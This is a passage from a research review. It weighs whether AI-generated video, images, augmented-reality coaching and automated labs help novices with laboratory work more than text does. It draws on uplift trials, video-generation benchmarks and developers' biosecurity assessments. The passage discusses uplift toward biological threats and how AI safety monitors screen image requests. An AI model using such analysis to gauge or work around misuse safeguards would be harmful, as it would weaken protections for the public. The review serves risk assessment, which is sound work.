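| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| A test confirmed the intended product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The published counts for the internet group are inconsistent. The paper's text gives one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but a total of three. The table lists two on the second attempt, which fits the total, so the table is probably right.

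This hardly affects the conclusion, because the groups are so small. If AI had made no difference, the AI group would still have led by at least this much on the first attempt about one time in four, by chance. By the end, the groups differed by one person. Experts also helped people who were stuck, so the results don't show how well anyone would have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with AI improving people's skills, but too few to measure by how much.

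Everyone in the AI group used text for the main task, and both groups could watch videos online, so the pilot is another small comparison between having a chatbot and not having one. Its observations about voice and cameras are useful for designing an assistant, but they come from an early product that participants had barely learned to use.

### Why are the gains larger on written problems?

AI has helped novices much more with biology on a screen than with work in the laboratory. In the on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without it. In the Active Site trial, which tested laboratory work, the best estimate was that novices with AI did 1.42 times as well, though this was uncertain.

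(The study's headline figure of 4.16 comes with a confidence interval for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentages. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5% to about 18%, close to the 17% that the researchers found. It therefore shouldn't be set directly beside the Active Site trial's risk ratio.)

The 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems and had up to 13 hours for the hardest. On one test of practical knowledge about viruses, people with AI scored 28% and people without it scored 5%. Participants with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

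The two studies used different people, tasks and measures of success, and neither varied the medium. The contrast between their results therefore can't show whether text is enough to teach knowledge, or whether only a demonstration could have supplied the gain that was missing in the laboratory.

The simplest explanation is that a written problem only requires an answer, so if a model gives the right one, the participant just has to recognise it and copy it down. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, which suggests that some participants did more to lower the score than to raise it. In a laboratory, a person with the right answer still has to carry out the work, notice if something goes wrong and try again, and the benefit of the model's help can be lost at any of these stages.

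Some of those losses come from lack of skill, and a demonstration might prevent a few of them. Others come from misreading an instruction, ordering the wrong thing, losing patience or having too little time. The gap between the two studies reflects all of these causes, so we can't use its size to estimate how much a demonstration would add.

One result suggests that AI helped with on-screen tasks mainly by finding information. In a set of long virology problems, people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the main published paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage because people no longer had to find the information. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to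 help.

If their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit comes from finding the right source quickly, so AI would help less where people already have good papers or videos. A model that generates demonstrations would likewise help most where no good video exists.

Zhang and colleagues call AI's effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question. The Active Site trial partly answered it for 2025 models, but neither study shows how well a novice would do with an AI model that could demonstrate steps as well as describe them.

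### What has changed since 2025?

The models in all three studies are now old. Participants in the Active Site trial started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. They gained a small benefit from the models available that summer, and people using today's models might gain considerably more.

The trial may also have understated what the models of the time could do. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, argues this in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. Righetti's example is the people who never uploaded an image, though Righetti thinks more data is needed to know whether uploading helps. Other people might also later build tools that make the same model more helpful.

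That caution seems justified, since people who uploaded more images did no better in the trial, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might be expected to get a novice better advice than a poor description would. The models of 2025 may have been poor at reading such photographs, or people may have uploaded them only when they were already in trouble. Practice with AI may not be enough to improve results either, since the people who used it most were not clearly more successful than the rest.

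The trial could have overstated what novices can do elsewhere, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning task, and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of carrying the product of one into the next. But it could also have understated their ability, because participants could use their assigned resources only during sessions and weren't allowed to study at home, where a determined person might watch hours of video. Eight weeks may have been too short as well, especially for tasks that most people never finished.

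No larger public trial of novices in a wet lab seems to have followed. Recent work has focused on testing the models. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images. These tasks can help test whether a model could understand what a novice shows it. But no novice takes part, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a beginner could follow the model's advice, or would follow it better after watching a video.

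## Can generated images and video show a procedure correctly?

Current models can show a procedure correctly some of the time. In tests from 2026, the best video generators usually drew the right objects, but they often left out a step, showed steps in the wrong order or ended before the task was finished. All the tests used harmless subjects such as cooking and crafts. Nobody attempted the tasks after watching, so the tests measure the footage's accuracy, not how much a novice could learn from it.

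### How a model makes a video

A video generator learns from a large collection of captioned videos. Google's *Veo*, a report on the Veo 3 model, outlines the usual method, latent diffusion, which developers also use for still images. Software compresses each training video into a smaller set of numbers. The developers add random noise to those numbers and train a network to remove it. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's request. The software then converts the result into video.

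This training rewards footage that looks real. It doesn't directly check that a bowl holds the same amount of flour from one moment to the next, or that somebody added the yeast before kneading. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is one reason generated video breaks physical laws. It also notes that online video is full of common movements and cinematic editing but has relatively few clear views of one object acting on another. Google noticed that Veo 3 tended to produce frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles, which are better suited to film trailers than to teaching.

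A video also has to show details that a writer can leave out. "Tie the string around the box" doesn't specify which hand holds the knot, but a video must show one hand or the other. If the request doesn't specify a detail, the model fills in a plausible one.

Longer procedures are also harder to show correctly. Google's latest video model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, makes clips of up to 15 seconds, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026). A longer lesson needs several clips, and the last frame of one is often used as the first frame of the next, so a mistake can carry over. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would get all of a ten-step procedure right only about 35% of the time.

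### Physical errors

Zhang, Jing and colleagues gave five models the first frame and a caption from each of nearly 2,500 real clips and had them generate their own versions. Ninety people with science or engineering degrees then looked for physical errors, such as an object vanishing or a piece of ice growing as it melted. They found at least one error in 83.3% of the generated clips that showed an onlooker's view and 93.5% of those that showed the view of the person doing the work. The second view is closer to what learners see when they look at their own hands.

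The researchers chose scenes with a clear physical process, so the rates for ordinary footage may be lower. A physical error doesn't always spoil a lesson. If a spoon in the background flickers, the viewer can still learn how to fold the dough.

Kling 2.5 did best on the onlooker's view, with errors in 73.8% of clips. The annotators found errors in 79% of Sora 2's onlooker clips and 97% of its first-person ones, although OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) had advertised more accurate physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) used an AI model to write and answer detailed questions about each video, and gave Sora 2 a score of 0.95 for showing the right objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics. A demonstration depends mostly on the actions, so a model that draws objects well can still produce poor demonstrations.

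### Errors in the steps

*Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested nine models on 54 how-to requests from 18 everyday topics. For each request, an AI model wrote an outline, and a video generator turned it into about a minute of footage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the videos. The best model was the open-weight MiniMax H3. About 87% of the factual statements Gemini extracted from MiniMax H3's videos were correct, and the videos scored 76 out of 100 for helpfulness. All nine models scored lowest on clarity, meaning how easy their videos were to follow.

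Some of the errors would defeat the purpose of the lesson. One video showed a blood-pressure cuff on the forearm, although the monitor was designed for the upper arm. Another was supposed to show how to put up curtains, but the curtains were already hanging when it began. That video scored zero for completeness, although everything in it was factually correct.

*SemComp-Bench* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked only the result, not the steps. A model might get a photograph of a banknote and a request to fold it into a turtle. To pass, the video had to show a finished turtle made from that banknote, without swapping objects or jumping to another scene. An AI grader passed 37.8% of the videos from the best model, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Seedance 2.0 scored highest for visual and physical quality, at 91.8%, but only 20.0% of its videos passed. They usually showed the requested result, but failed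 mainly because objects changed along the way or the scene jumped, which would also make it hard for a viewer to follow how one thing became another.

Without a starting photograph, HunyuanVideo showed the requested result in 83% of cases when the request described the finished object in detail, but in only 55% when the request was brief. A novice may not know what the finished object should look like well enough to describe it in detail.

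*WorldGuide* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates videos of tasks such as cooking and origami. It chooses one action, generates a clip of it and uses that clip to choose the next action. When scored by Gemini, its videos completed the task 33.3% of the time on one test set and 47.7% on another. MiniMax H3 scored 29.9% and 32.7%, even though the researchers gave it a correct list of actions for the first set. In MiniMax H3's fried rice video, the rice was already seasoned near the start, then plain rice went in and the pan changed.

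Deria and colleagues also had an AI grade the written steps separately from the footage. It judged that WorldGuide's steps would have achieved the goal 92% of the time if carried out properly, but only a third of the videos showed the task completed. Supplying correct steps raised that share to just 39%. Wang and Chen saw the same problem in individual videos. In one, the written step was to open a car's passenger door, but the footage showed the driver's side. For everyday tasks, a novice might currently get more accurate instructions from the written plan than from the video made from it.

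*LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to laboratory work. It covers 204 short, ordinary laboratory tasks, and each model starts from a picture of the real workspace. When people graded the videos, MiniMax H3 again came first, with 44.3 out of 100. The most common failures were missing steps, steps in the wrong order and actions on the wrong object, often in footage that otherwise looked convincing. Fu and colleagues conclude that current models are unreliable as a sole source of laboratory instruction.

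| Test | What the video had to show | Grader | Best model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues | An event without physical errors | Trained people | Kling 2.5 as onlooker, Wan 2.2 in first person | 26% and 17% of clips free of errors |
| Wang and Chen | A useful answer to a how-to question | AI | MiniMax H3 | 76 out of 100 for helpfulness |
| Tu and colleagues | The finished result, made from the object in the photograph | AI | HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 37.8% of videos |
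| Deria and colleagues | A completed cooking, craft or similar task | AI | WorldGuide | 33.3% and 47.7% of videos |
| Fu and colleagues | A short, ordinary laboratory task | People | MiniMax H3 | 44.3 out of 100 |

These results aren't on the same scale. The 44.3, for example, is an average score, not the percentage of videos that were correct. Each score combines visual accuracy with completion, and a video that misses two essential points gets zero.

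The AI-graded results are probably too generous. In *Physion-Eval*, Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to flag about three-quarters of the clips with obvious errors that were shown from an onlooker's view, and 90% of those shown in first person. Fu and colleagues found that an AI grader gave one weak model 22 points, while people gave it 3, although the AI and human scores for MiniMax H3 were close. Wang and Chen describe a video that got a perfect score for factual accuracy despite showing the wrong buttons on a device.

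But the models are improving quickly. In the laboratory test, Alibaba's Wan 2.2 scored 15.4 and its successor, Wan 3.0, scored 37.3. None of these tests included Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which came out in November 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page advertises "a leap in world understanding", but this developer's description doesn't show how often the model gets a procedure right.

### What have people learned from generated video?

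No public study seems to have compared learning a manual skill from generated video with learning it from a real recording. The existing studies cover facts and concepts, and most found little difference.

The largest study, reviewed in *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), is an experiment with 447 people in a management course. Those who watched AI-generated teaching videos did as well on a test as those who watched videos made by people, though they enjoyed the experience slightly less. *Comparing teacher-made and AI-assisted teaching videos for thyroid eye disease* also found no significant difference in test scores between trainee doctors who watched the two kinds of video. Both groups scored higher five minutes after watching but had lost the gain a week later.

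These results don't carry over well to demonstrations. In the management course, an AI model wrote the script and a generated presenter delivered it. Such a video can teach well if the words are right, regardless of what the presenter's hands do, but a video about tying a knot has to show the hand movements correctly because they are what it teaches.

In other studies, researchers asked for opinions. *The Reel Deal* (2025) reports that learners who watched short AI-generated videos rated their own competence higher than non-viewers rated theirs. But Kardas and O'Brien found that people can grow more confident from watching without getting any better.

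### What does a recording prove?

A real recording of somebody folding a paper crane is evidence that those folds once produced a crane, though an editor may have cut the failures or the person may have faked the result. Even then, the recording shows something a person physically did. A generated video shows only what the model's training made likely, and perhaps nobody has ever made a crane with those folds.

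This difference matters most for details that nobody thought to mention, such as the short lead in Collins's laser study. A generated film of the laser would also show a lead of some length, but the viewer would have no reason to trust that length.

An AI model can also help by finding a real recording instead of generating one. The recording keeps whatever value it had as evidence, and the novice saves time searching. A generated clip could help more, but there is less evidence behind it.

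Labels help people tell generated footage from real footage to some extent. OpenAI attaches information about a video's origin to Sora 2's output and puts a visible moving watermark on downloads. Google uses a watermark called SynthID, which people can't see but software can detect. These labels don't indicate whether the steps shown are correct.

### Tailoring and the errors a novice can't see

The main advantage of generating a video would be that it could be tailored to the viewer's own tools and mistakes, but the evidence that tailoring improves learning is weak. In *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (2026), experts watched a generated lesson on a science or mathematics topic, saw a plausible wrong answer, and then watched a second video made to correct it. Almost 97% thought this would teach better than the lesson alone. But the researchers had invented the wrong answer, no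 learner took a test, and any second video would have added more teaching, tailored or not.

A randomised trial, *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025), did measure learning. Students taught by a responsive AI agent felt more in control of their learning than those who took a standard online course. Both groups scored higher on the final test than students taught by a human, by almost the same margin. The agent's responsiveness therefore seems to have added little to learning, although the trial again measured knowledge rather than manual skill.

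Tailoring may also be most useful where generated video is least accurate. Wang and Chen found that models usually drew familiar things such as eggs and paper aeroplanes correctly, but often invented features for particular products. Beginners can already find good recordings for common tools, so they have more to gain from a generated video when their tool is unusual, but the model was probably trained on less footage of it.

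Whether the errors matter depends partly on whether the viewer notices them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues showed untrained people a mix of real clips and generated clips with clear physical errors. For clips filmed from an onlooker's view, people called the faulty ones realistic less often than the real ones, by 25 to 37 percentage points depending on the model. For first-person clips, the gap was 48 to 62 points. The gap would be 100 points if viewers caught every error and trusted every real clip, so they noticed many of the errors but far from all.

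Those errors break rules everybody knows, such as that objects don't vanish. Errors in a procedure are harder to spot. A blood-pressure cuff on the forearm breaks no law of physics, and only somebody who knows how the monitor works would notice the mistake. Generating several versions and choosing the best is also of limited help, because the novice has to know which one is best.

Generated video is less of a handicap when failure is obvious, quick and inexpensive, because people can then discover the mistake by trying the task and look for another video. Someone who follows a bad video about paper cranes ends up with crumpled paper, but someone who puts a blood pressure cuff in the wrong place still gets a reading and may believe it.

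A novice could also check the video against written instructions and catch a missing step or steps in the wrong order. But they couldn't use the text to confirm that the hands were moving correctly, which is what they wanted the video for.

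## Do live guidance, augmented reality and robots change the comparison?

Live guidance changes the comparison because it can respond to a learner's mistakes, which neither text nor a recording can do. Robots change it more, because a person may not need to learn the skill. Coaching and visual overlays have helped trainees in small surgical trials, but developers have mostly shown AI laboratory assistants in demonstrations without a control group. The people in these studies were mostly medical students, junior doctors or scientists doing legitimate work with good equipment, so the studies offer only indirect evidence about untrained people attempting dangerous work.

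### Watching, marking and doing

A person or an AI model can watch the learner through a camera, compare what the learner has done with what should have happened, and suggest a change. The learner then tries again while the assistant watches.

A text chatbot can respond too, but only to what the user tells it. A baker who doesn't notice that the dough needs more kneading won't mention it, but a camera might show it.

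An overlay, also called augmented reality, usually appears in a headset or on a screen, and might draw a line on the dough where the baker should cut. The software has to keep the line in place as the baker moves, but it doesn't have to detect whether the baker follows it. Some headsets only replay a recording of an expert's movements in three dimensions. A study of augmented reality therefore isn't necessarily a study of feedback.

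A bread machine does the kneading and baking, and its owner may never learn to do either.

### Coaching from a distance

Much of the evidence on remote coaching comes from surgery. *Smart glasses-assisted telementoring in inguinal hernia repair* (Carruezzo, Goglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in which three trainee surgeons carried out 45 hernia repairs. In a third of the operations, the senior surgeon at the table gave no advice and stepped in only if something went wrong. In another third, the senior surgeon advised the trainee and demonstrated techniques. In the rest, the senior surgeon gave no advice, but the trainee wore smart glasses that sent video to an expert elsewhere, who advised them by voice.

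| Outcome | No coaching | Coaching at the table | Coaching through glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the local anaesthetic correctly | 27% | 80% | 93% |
| Isolated the spermatic cord correctly | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| Average length of operation | 45 minutes | 44 minutes | 61 minutes |

Trainees did most of the other steps well with or without coaching. The large differences in the table are less reliable than they look, because the surgeon who scored every operation was also the remote coach. Good advice could prevent a mistake, so the scores measure how well trainees operated with help, not how much they learned. Each trainee also worked under all three conditions, so advice from a coached operation may have improved later uncoached ones.

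Other studies have compared remote coaches with coaches in the room. *From the operating room to the cloud* cites a synthesis of 66 studies by Erridge and colleagues, which found that the two were broadly similar in safety and effectiveness. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024), however, cites a review in which trainees were very satisfied with remote coaching, but their satisfaction didn't seem to lead to better clinical results or more learning. Both kinds of coach respond to the trainee, so these comparisons don't measure how much better coaching is than written instructions or a video.

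A remote coach also sees only what the camera shows. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes simulated emergencies in which ambulance crews wore glasses so that a distant doctor could see the patient. These crews had fewer communication breakdowns than crews using radio, but their calls took longer than phone calls. On average, the crew and the doctor shared visual attention only about 56% of the time, and missed views made coordination harder. The coach also can't feel how hard the learner is pressing.

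### Overlays in surgical training

*Augmented Reality in Surgical Training* (El Ashry, El Ashry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies with 347 trainees. Nine found that augmented reality improved at least one measure of performance. The studies were too different to average, but six of the randomised trials show how much the effect depends on the type of overlay and on what the comparison group received.

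| Task | Trainees | Augmented reality | Comparison | Result (augmented reality first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a patient to heart and lung support | 21 | Step-by-step guide in a headset | Instructions on paper or video | 18 and 53 knowledge errors on the harder procedure, no change in handling errors |
| Stitching | 38 | Expert's movements replayed in 3D | Ordinary video | Overall ratings of 16.0 and 15.5, no significant difference |
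| Drilling a model of skull bone | 21 | Overlay lined up with the model | Anatomy review, video and manual | 19.5 and 12 points out of 25 |
| Placing a drain in a model brain | 16 | Overlay to guide placement | No guidance | Missed the target by 11.9 mm and 19.9 mm |
| Basic keyhole surgery | 40 | Instructor's gestures shown on the screen | Instructor's voice only | 0.18 and 1.94 errors per task |
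| Keyhole skills and gallbladder removal | 60 | Instructor's gestures shown on the screen | Instructor's voice only | Complications in 13.3% and 40% |

In the heart and lung trial, students with the headset made about a third as many knowledge errors, but their handling was no better. This fits poorly with the idea that visual guidance mainly improves physical skill. The students may have benefited mostly from seeing the next step in front of them, and a well-placed printed list might have provided some of that benefit.

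The stitching trial comes closest to comparing an overlay with video alone. Replaying the expert's movements in 3D made no detectable difference. El Ashry and colleagues take this to mean that augmented reality was no worse than video, but a trial of 38 people could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

The group with the overlay did much better in the drilling trial, although the comparison group had a video as well as a manual. A video can show where to drill, but the viewer still has to find that place on their own model. The overlay marks it on the model. El Ashry and colleagues found the largest benefits in tasks like this, where trainees had to locate things in three dimensions.

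It is less clear how much skill trainees keep once the overlay is gone. In the drain trial, untrained students with the overlay did about as well as trained students without it, perhaps because they relied largely on the overlay to aim. Another study, with only eight trainee neurosurgeons, included a final test without augmented reality. Those who had trained with it located a weakened blood vessel with an average error of 2.1 mm, compared with 5.9 mm for the others. But none of the 11 studies tested whether the benefit lasted long after training.

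Retention matters less for uplift than for training surgeons, because someone who can keep using an aid may not need to remember what it showed them.

El Ashry and colleagues also say that augmented reality can close the gap between novices and experts, but the study they cite included only one novice who used it and one who didn't. The novices' results could differ because of the people rather than the technology. *The Role of Augmented Reality in Surgical Training*, an earlier review, likewise warns that most of the evidence comes from small, single-centre studies. It also lists practical problems, including visual fatigue and difficulty lining up the overlay with a real body.

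There is less evidence from industry. Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarises a 2026 study of naval maintenance by Fan and colleagues in which augmented reality sped up work and made it easier for inexperienced workers to start. Faster work doesn't necessarily mean that augmented reality lets people do tasks they couldn't do without it.

### Is it the feedback or the picture?

Text and video may both be inadequate for novices because neither gives feedback. If so, the choice between them matters less than whether someone is watching the novice work and giving feedback.

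The hernia trial supports this view. The glasses overlaid nothing on what the trainee saw, so the remote expert could help only by talking, yet trainees did at least as well as those whose coach could also demonstrate. Demonstrations seem to have added little once an expert was watching and giving advice. But these trainees had each already done the operation at least five times, so they knew what it should look like. A beginner might not understand the advice without seeing the technique first.

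The keyhole surgery trials are evidence against it. In each trial, both groups heard an instructor's guidance, but only one group could also see the instructor's gestures on the screen. In the trial of basic tasks, the group that saw the gestures made about a tenth as many errors. Eye-tracking suggests this was because they found the right place to look faster, in 0.2 seconds compared with 2 seconds for the voice-only group. In another trial, trainees who saw the gestures achieved an important safety check in 79.5% of gallbladder removals, compared with 41.4% for the voice-only group.

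Feedback is therefore probably a large part of what text and video lack, but pictures can make feedback easier to follow. The instructors in the keyhole trials pointed at the trainee's own work as it happened, which a recording can't do. Their success is a reason to take live visual guidance seriously, but it doesn't show that ordinary video would beat text.

### Can AI give the feedback?

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory assistant developed mainly at Stanford and Princeton. A scientist wears glasses that send video to a server. Every five to ten seconds, an AI model compares a short clip with the written protocol. The glasses then show or speak the next step or a warning. This should be fast enough to catch a skipped step but is probably too slow to correct a hand movement as it happens.

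The model has to recognise a mistake before it can give useful feedback. To test whether models can do this, the researchers filmed more than 200 laboratory sessions and had experts mark the errors. Leading general models of the time scored about 2 out of 5 at finding them. The team then trained its own model on laboratory videos, and the largest version was more than 90% accurate at detecting errors in videos set aside for testing. Those videos came from the same collections as the training videos, so LabOS might do worse in an unfamiliar laboratory. General models have improved since 2025 and might now do much better than those tested.

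There is much less evidence that LabOS helps people do better. LabOS recorded experts at work, then guided junior scientists through a cell-engineering task, which they completed with more than 80% efficiency. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that the junior scientists had trained with LabOS for a week, and that Cong, who co-leads the project, couldn't tell their results from experts' results.

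But Cong and colleagues report no control group, so the junior scientists might have done just as well after a week with the protocol, a video of the expert or a helpful colleague. They also already worked in science, so they weren't novices in the relevant sense. Kourosh Darvish, an outside researcher interviewed by Scientific American, called the work promising but stressed the need for common standards and validation.

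The same team has since introduced a medical version, MedOS. According to its project page, the system helped nurses and medical students match senior doctors' diagnostic precision, which is a measure of judgement rather than manual skill.

ICT&Health's *Surgeons learn independently with AI and XR technology* describes an AI coach that used a first-person camera to monitor surgical trainees and correct them. The principal investigator, Nelson Stone, said it was 99.9% accurate in guiding a crucial step. That suggests the advice was reliable, but measuring how much it helped would require comparing these trainees with others who learned another way.

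*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. It presents APEX, a mixed-reality assistant for microfabrication (making very small devices), and compares novices who used it with novices who had only the equipment manual. But APEX adds both visual guidance and feedback, so the comparison can't show which of them helps.

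Good feedback can also be unwelcome. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists mostly wanted an assistant that stayed in the background until asked for help and interrupted only for critical errors. Many preferred text on a large screen or a signal such as a flashing light. Some of the Los Alamos volunteers also disliked being interrupted. But novices miss more of their own mistakes, so they may need more interruptions than an experienced scientist would tolerate.

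### When a machine does the work

A robot replaces skill without teaching it, so someone who relied on one needs a similar machine to repeat the work in another laboratory, unlike someone who has learned the technique. The choice between text and video also stops mattering for any step the robot performs, because the robot runs on code and doesn't need a demonstration.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a recent example. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that its AI agents search the literature, design an experiment, write the code, run the instruments and use the results to revise the plan. The developers gave the agents a plain-language description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to control it. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and recover it accurately. The study appeared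 in Nature in November 2026.

Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, replenished supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. Turner thinks that such laboratories lower the barriers to risky work, but adds that the study neither shows that novices could do dangerous work nor measures how much help they would get.

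OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a similar project, which Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Over six months, GPT-5 designed nearly 30,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and an automated laboratory tested them. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous best.

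Ginkgo's staff mostly prepared materials and loaded and unloaded the machines, but they also had to solve problems. In the first round, repeated tests of the same mixture gave quite different results. GPT-5's notes mentioned this, and the staff changed how they prepared some ingredients, checking some by hand, until the results became more consistent. A novice who could only type a request would probably have been stuck here.

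People also have to judge whether a result is what it seems. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper reporting that A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new materials. The paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

Automation therefore takes over much of the handling, which is the part of the work that demonstrations teach best. The remaining work includes adapting procedures and finding out why something failed, skills that Jia and colleagues estimate take months or years to learn.

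However, the person requesting an experiment may not need these skills if the laboratory's staff have them. That person's main obstacle is then getting access to the laboratory and permission to run the experiment. AutoDNA first tests its code in a simulation, which can catch errors such as trying to measure a sample that isn't in the instrument yet. But the simulation doesn't assess whether an experiment is dangerous, so Turner wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments separately and control who can use the system.

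## How do developers and regulators assess different kinds of output?

Developers mostly assess whether a model can convey dangerous facts, and they usually test this in text. OpenAI and Google have published a few assessments of images and video, but in each case the company or an expert judged the output, and no novice attempted a task after seeing it. The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York regulate models mostly by their size and the harm they could cause. None requires developers to find out whether a demonstration helps people more than text does.

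### OpenAI's video models

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing how they tested it and what safeguards they added. The *Sora System Card* (2024), for OpenAI's video generator, reported no evidence that Sora posed a significant CBRN risk. OpenAI reasoned that such risks are closely tied to scientific knowledge, which it considered beyond the scope of a video tool.

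OpenAI based this argument on what kind of tool Sora was and published no CBRN test to support it. Outside testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 videos with Sora, but they were looking for problems such as sexual content, violence and misinformation. Of the four severe risks OpenAI tracked at the time, it thought Sora might increase only one, persuasion.

The conclusion was probably right for a model whose clips lasted 20 seconds at most. But the reasoning has a gap, because a video generator doesn't have to supply the scientific knowledge itself. Somebody could get a bread recipe from a book and ask the generator only to show the kneading. The model would then need to reproduce how hands and dough move, which it can learn from footage. A better reason to doubt that the clip would help much is that generated videos often contain errors even when the model has the correct steps.

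OpenAI's September 2025 system card for Sora 2 doesn't mention CBRN and has no section on the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing severe risks. Testers looked for extremism and wrongdoing, and OpenAI published how often its filters caught several kinds of content, including self-harm and violence. The company may have assessed CBRN risk without publishing the results.

The 2024 argument had become weaker by then because Sora 2 could generate matching sound. Narration can explain a procedure while the video shows it, so the video can convey scientific facts even if the picture contains none. OpenAI's filters did check audio transcripts as well as video frames.

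According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the Sora app in April 2026 and planned to end developers' access that September. OpenAI's 2026 assessments cover images and speech.

### Images that might help a novice

OpenAI tried to get one of its image models to make images, such as infographics, that could help a novice produce dangerous substances (*ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, 2026). A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and judged that, in "limited cases", they were accurate enough to potentially give a novice uplift. OpenAI therefore set its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology.

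In the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model has high capability in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This threshold concerns what people could achieve with the model, whereas the expert judged only whether the images were accurate enough that they might help.

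Experts can judge an image's accuracy well because they can catch a wrong label or a missing step that a novice would overlook. They are less able to judge how a novice would understand the image, because experts can forget how much they know, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews suggested.

The review also can't show whether the picture format mattered. OpenAI doesn't report how many images the expert saw, or whether the same facts would have been just as useful in a paragraph. An infographic may be mostly words, and OpenAI advertised that Images 2.0 was much better at producing dense text. If the expert was worried mainly about accurate labels and lists, the finding is about the text in the images. The model could also search the web while preparing an image, so some of the facts may have been easy to find without the model.

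Images 2.0 could also make several images from one request. A series can show the stages of an action, so it is closer to a demonstration than a single infographic. OpenAI reports no separate result for image series.

OpenAI wrote a version of its biology policy for images and had an AI monitor apply it to requests, uploaded pictures and finished images. It tested the monitor on 772 images that the policy was meant to cover. OpenAI says the monitor caught about the same share of harmful material as its similar systems for text, and that its flags were correct about as often, but the company didn't publish either figure. It reported that 99% of requests designed to produce forbidden images ended safely, but that result covers many kinds of harm, including sexual content and violence, so it doesn't show how often biological images get through.

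The company also looks for patterns of misuse across a user's activity, including what the image monitor finds. This is sensible if people use text and pictures together, because a picture of an ordinary technique may look harmless to someone who can't see the written conversation around it.

### Answers drawn as pictures

OpenAI used a different test for its next major image release, described in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). It took questions written for language models, had the image model draw a picture containing both its reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the final answer. Neither version of the model reached the high threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close either version came.

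Suppose a test question is why a loaf of bread didn't rise. The model draws a page with a sketch of the dough, some notes and the words "The yeast was dead." The model gets the mark if that answer is right. The sketch doesn't affect the score, whether it's helpful or misleading. So the test measures whether the model can work out the answer and write it legibly in a picture.

The results are still useful because OpenAI can compare them with those of its text models on the same questions, and a high score would be a clear warning that the model could pass on dangerous facts. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have found the answer but garbled the words. A model could also fail the test because it is bad at theory, yet still draw excellent pictures of a technique.

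The two cards don't show that Images 2.5 is less dangerous than Images 2.0. OpenAI changed the test between the two releases, and it describes the newer model as better at accurate infographics. The same model could even produce both results, since a few accurate infographics might worry an expert even if the model got most exam questions wrong. OpenAI doesn't report repeating the expert review. It kept the earlier safeguards as a precaution, which makes sense because the new test didn't address the original reason for having them.

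OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity changed too. In April 2026, it ruled out meaningful risk from Images 2.0, reasoning that an image model can't write and run code. In September, it tested Images 2.5 for cybersecurity knowledge. That is an improvement, because an image can contain code or instructions for a person to use, even if the model can't run anything. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a newer card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

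### Google's tests of video

Google has published more than OpenAI about whether generated video could help someone make a weapon. For its report on Veo 3, Google evaluated false footage of attacks, educational videos about weapons technology, visual comparisons of dangerous materials and videos of how people store radioactive sources. The model consistently got the appearance of things wrong and handled physics poorly. Google concluded that it wasn't accurate enough to meaningfully help anyone cause harm.

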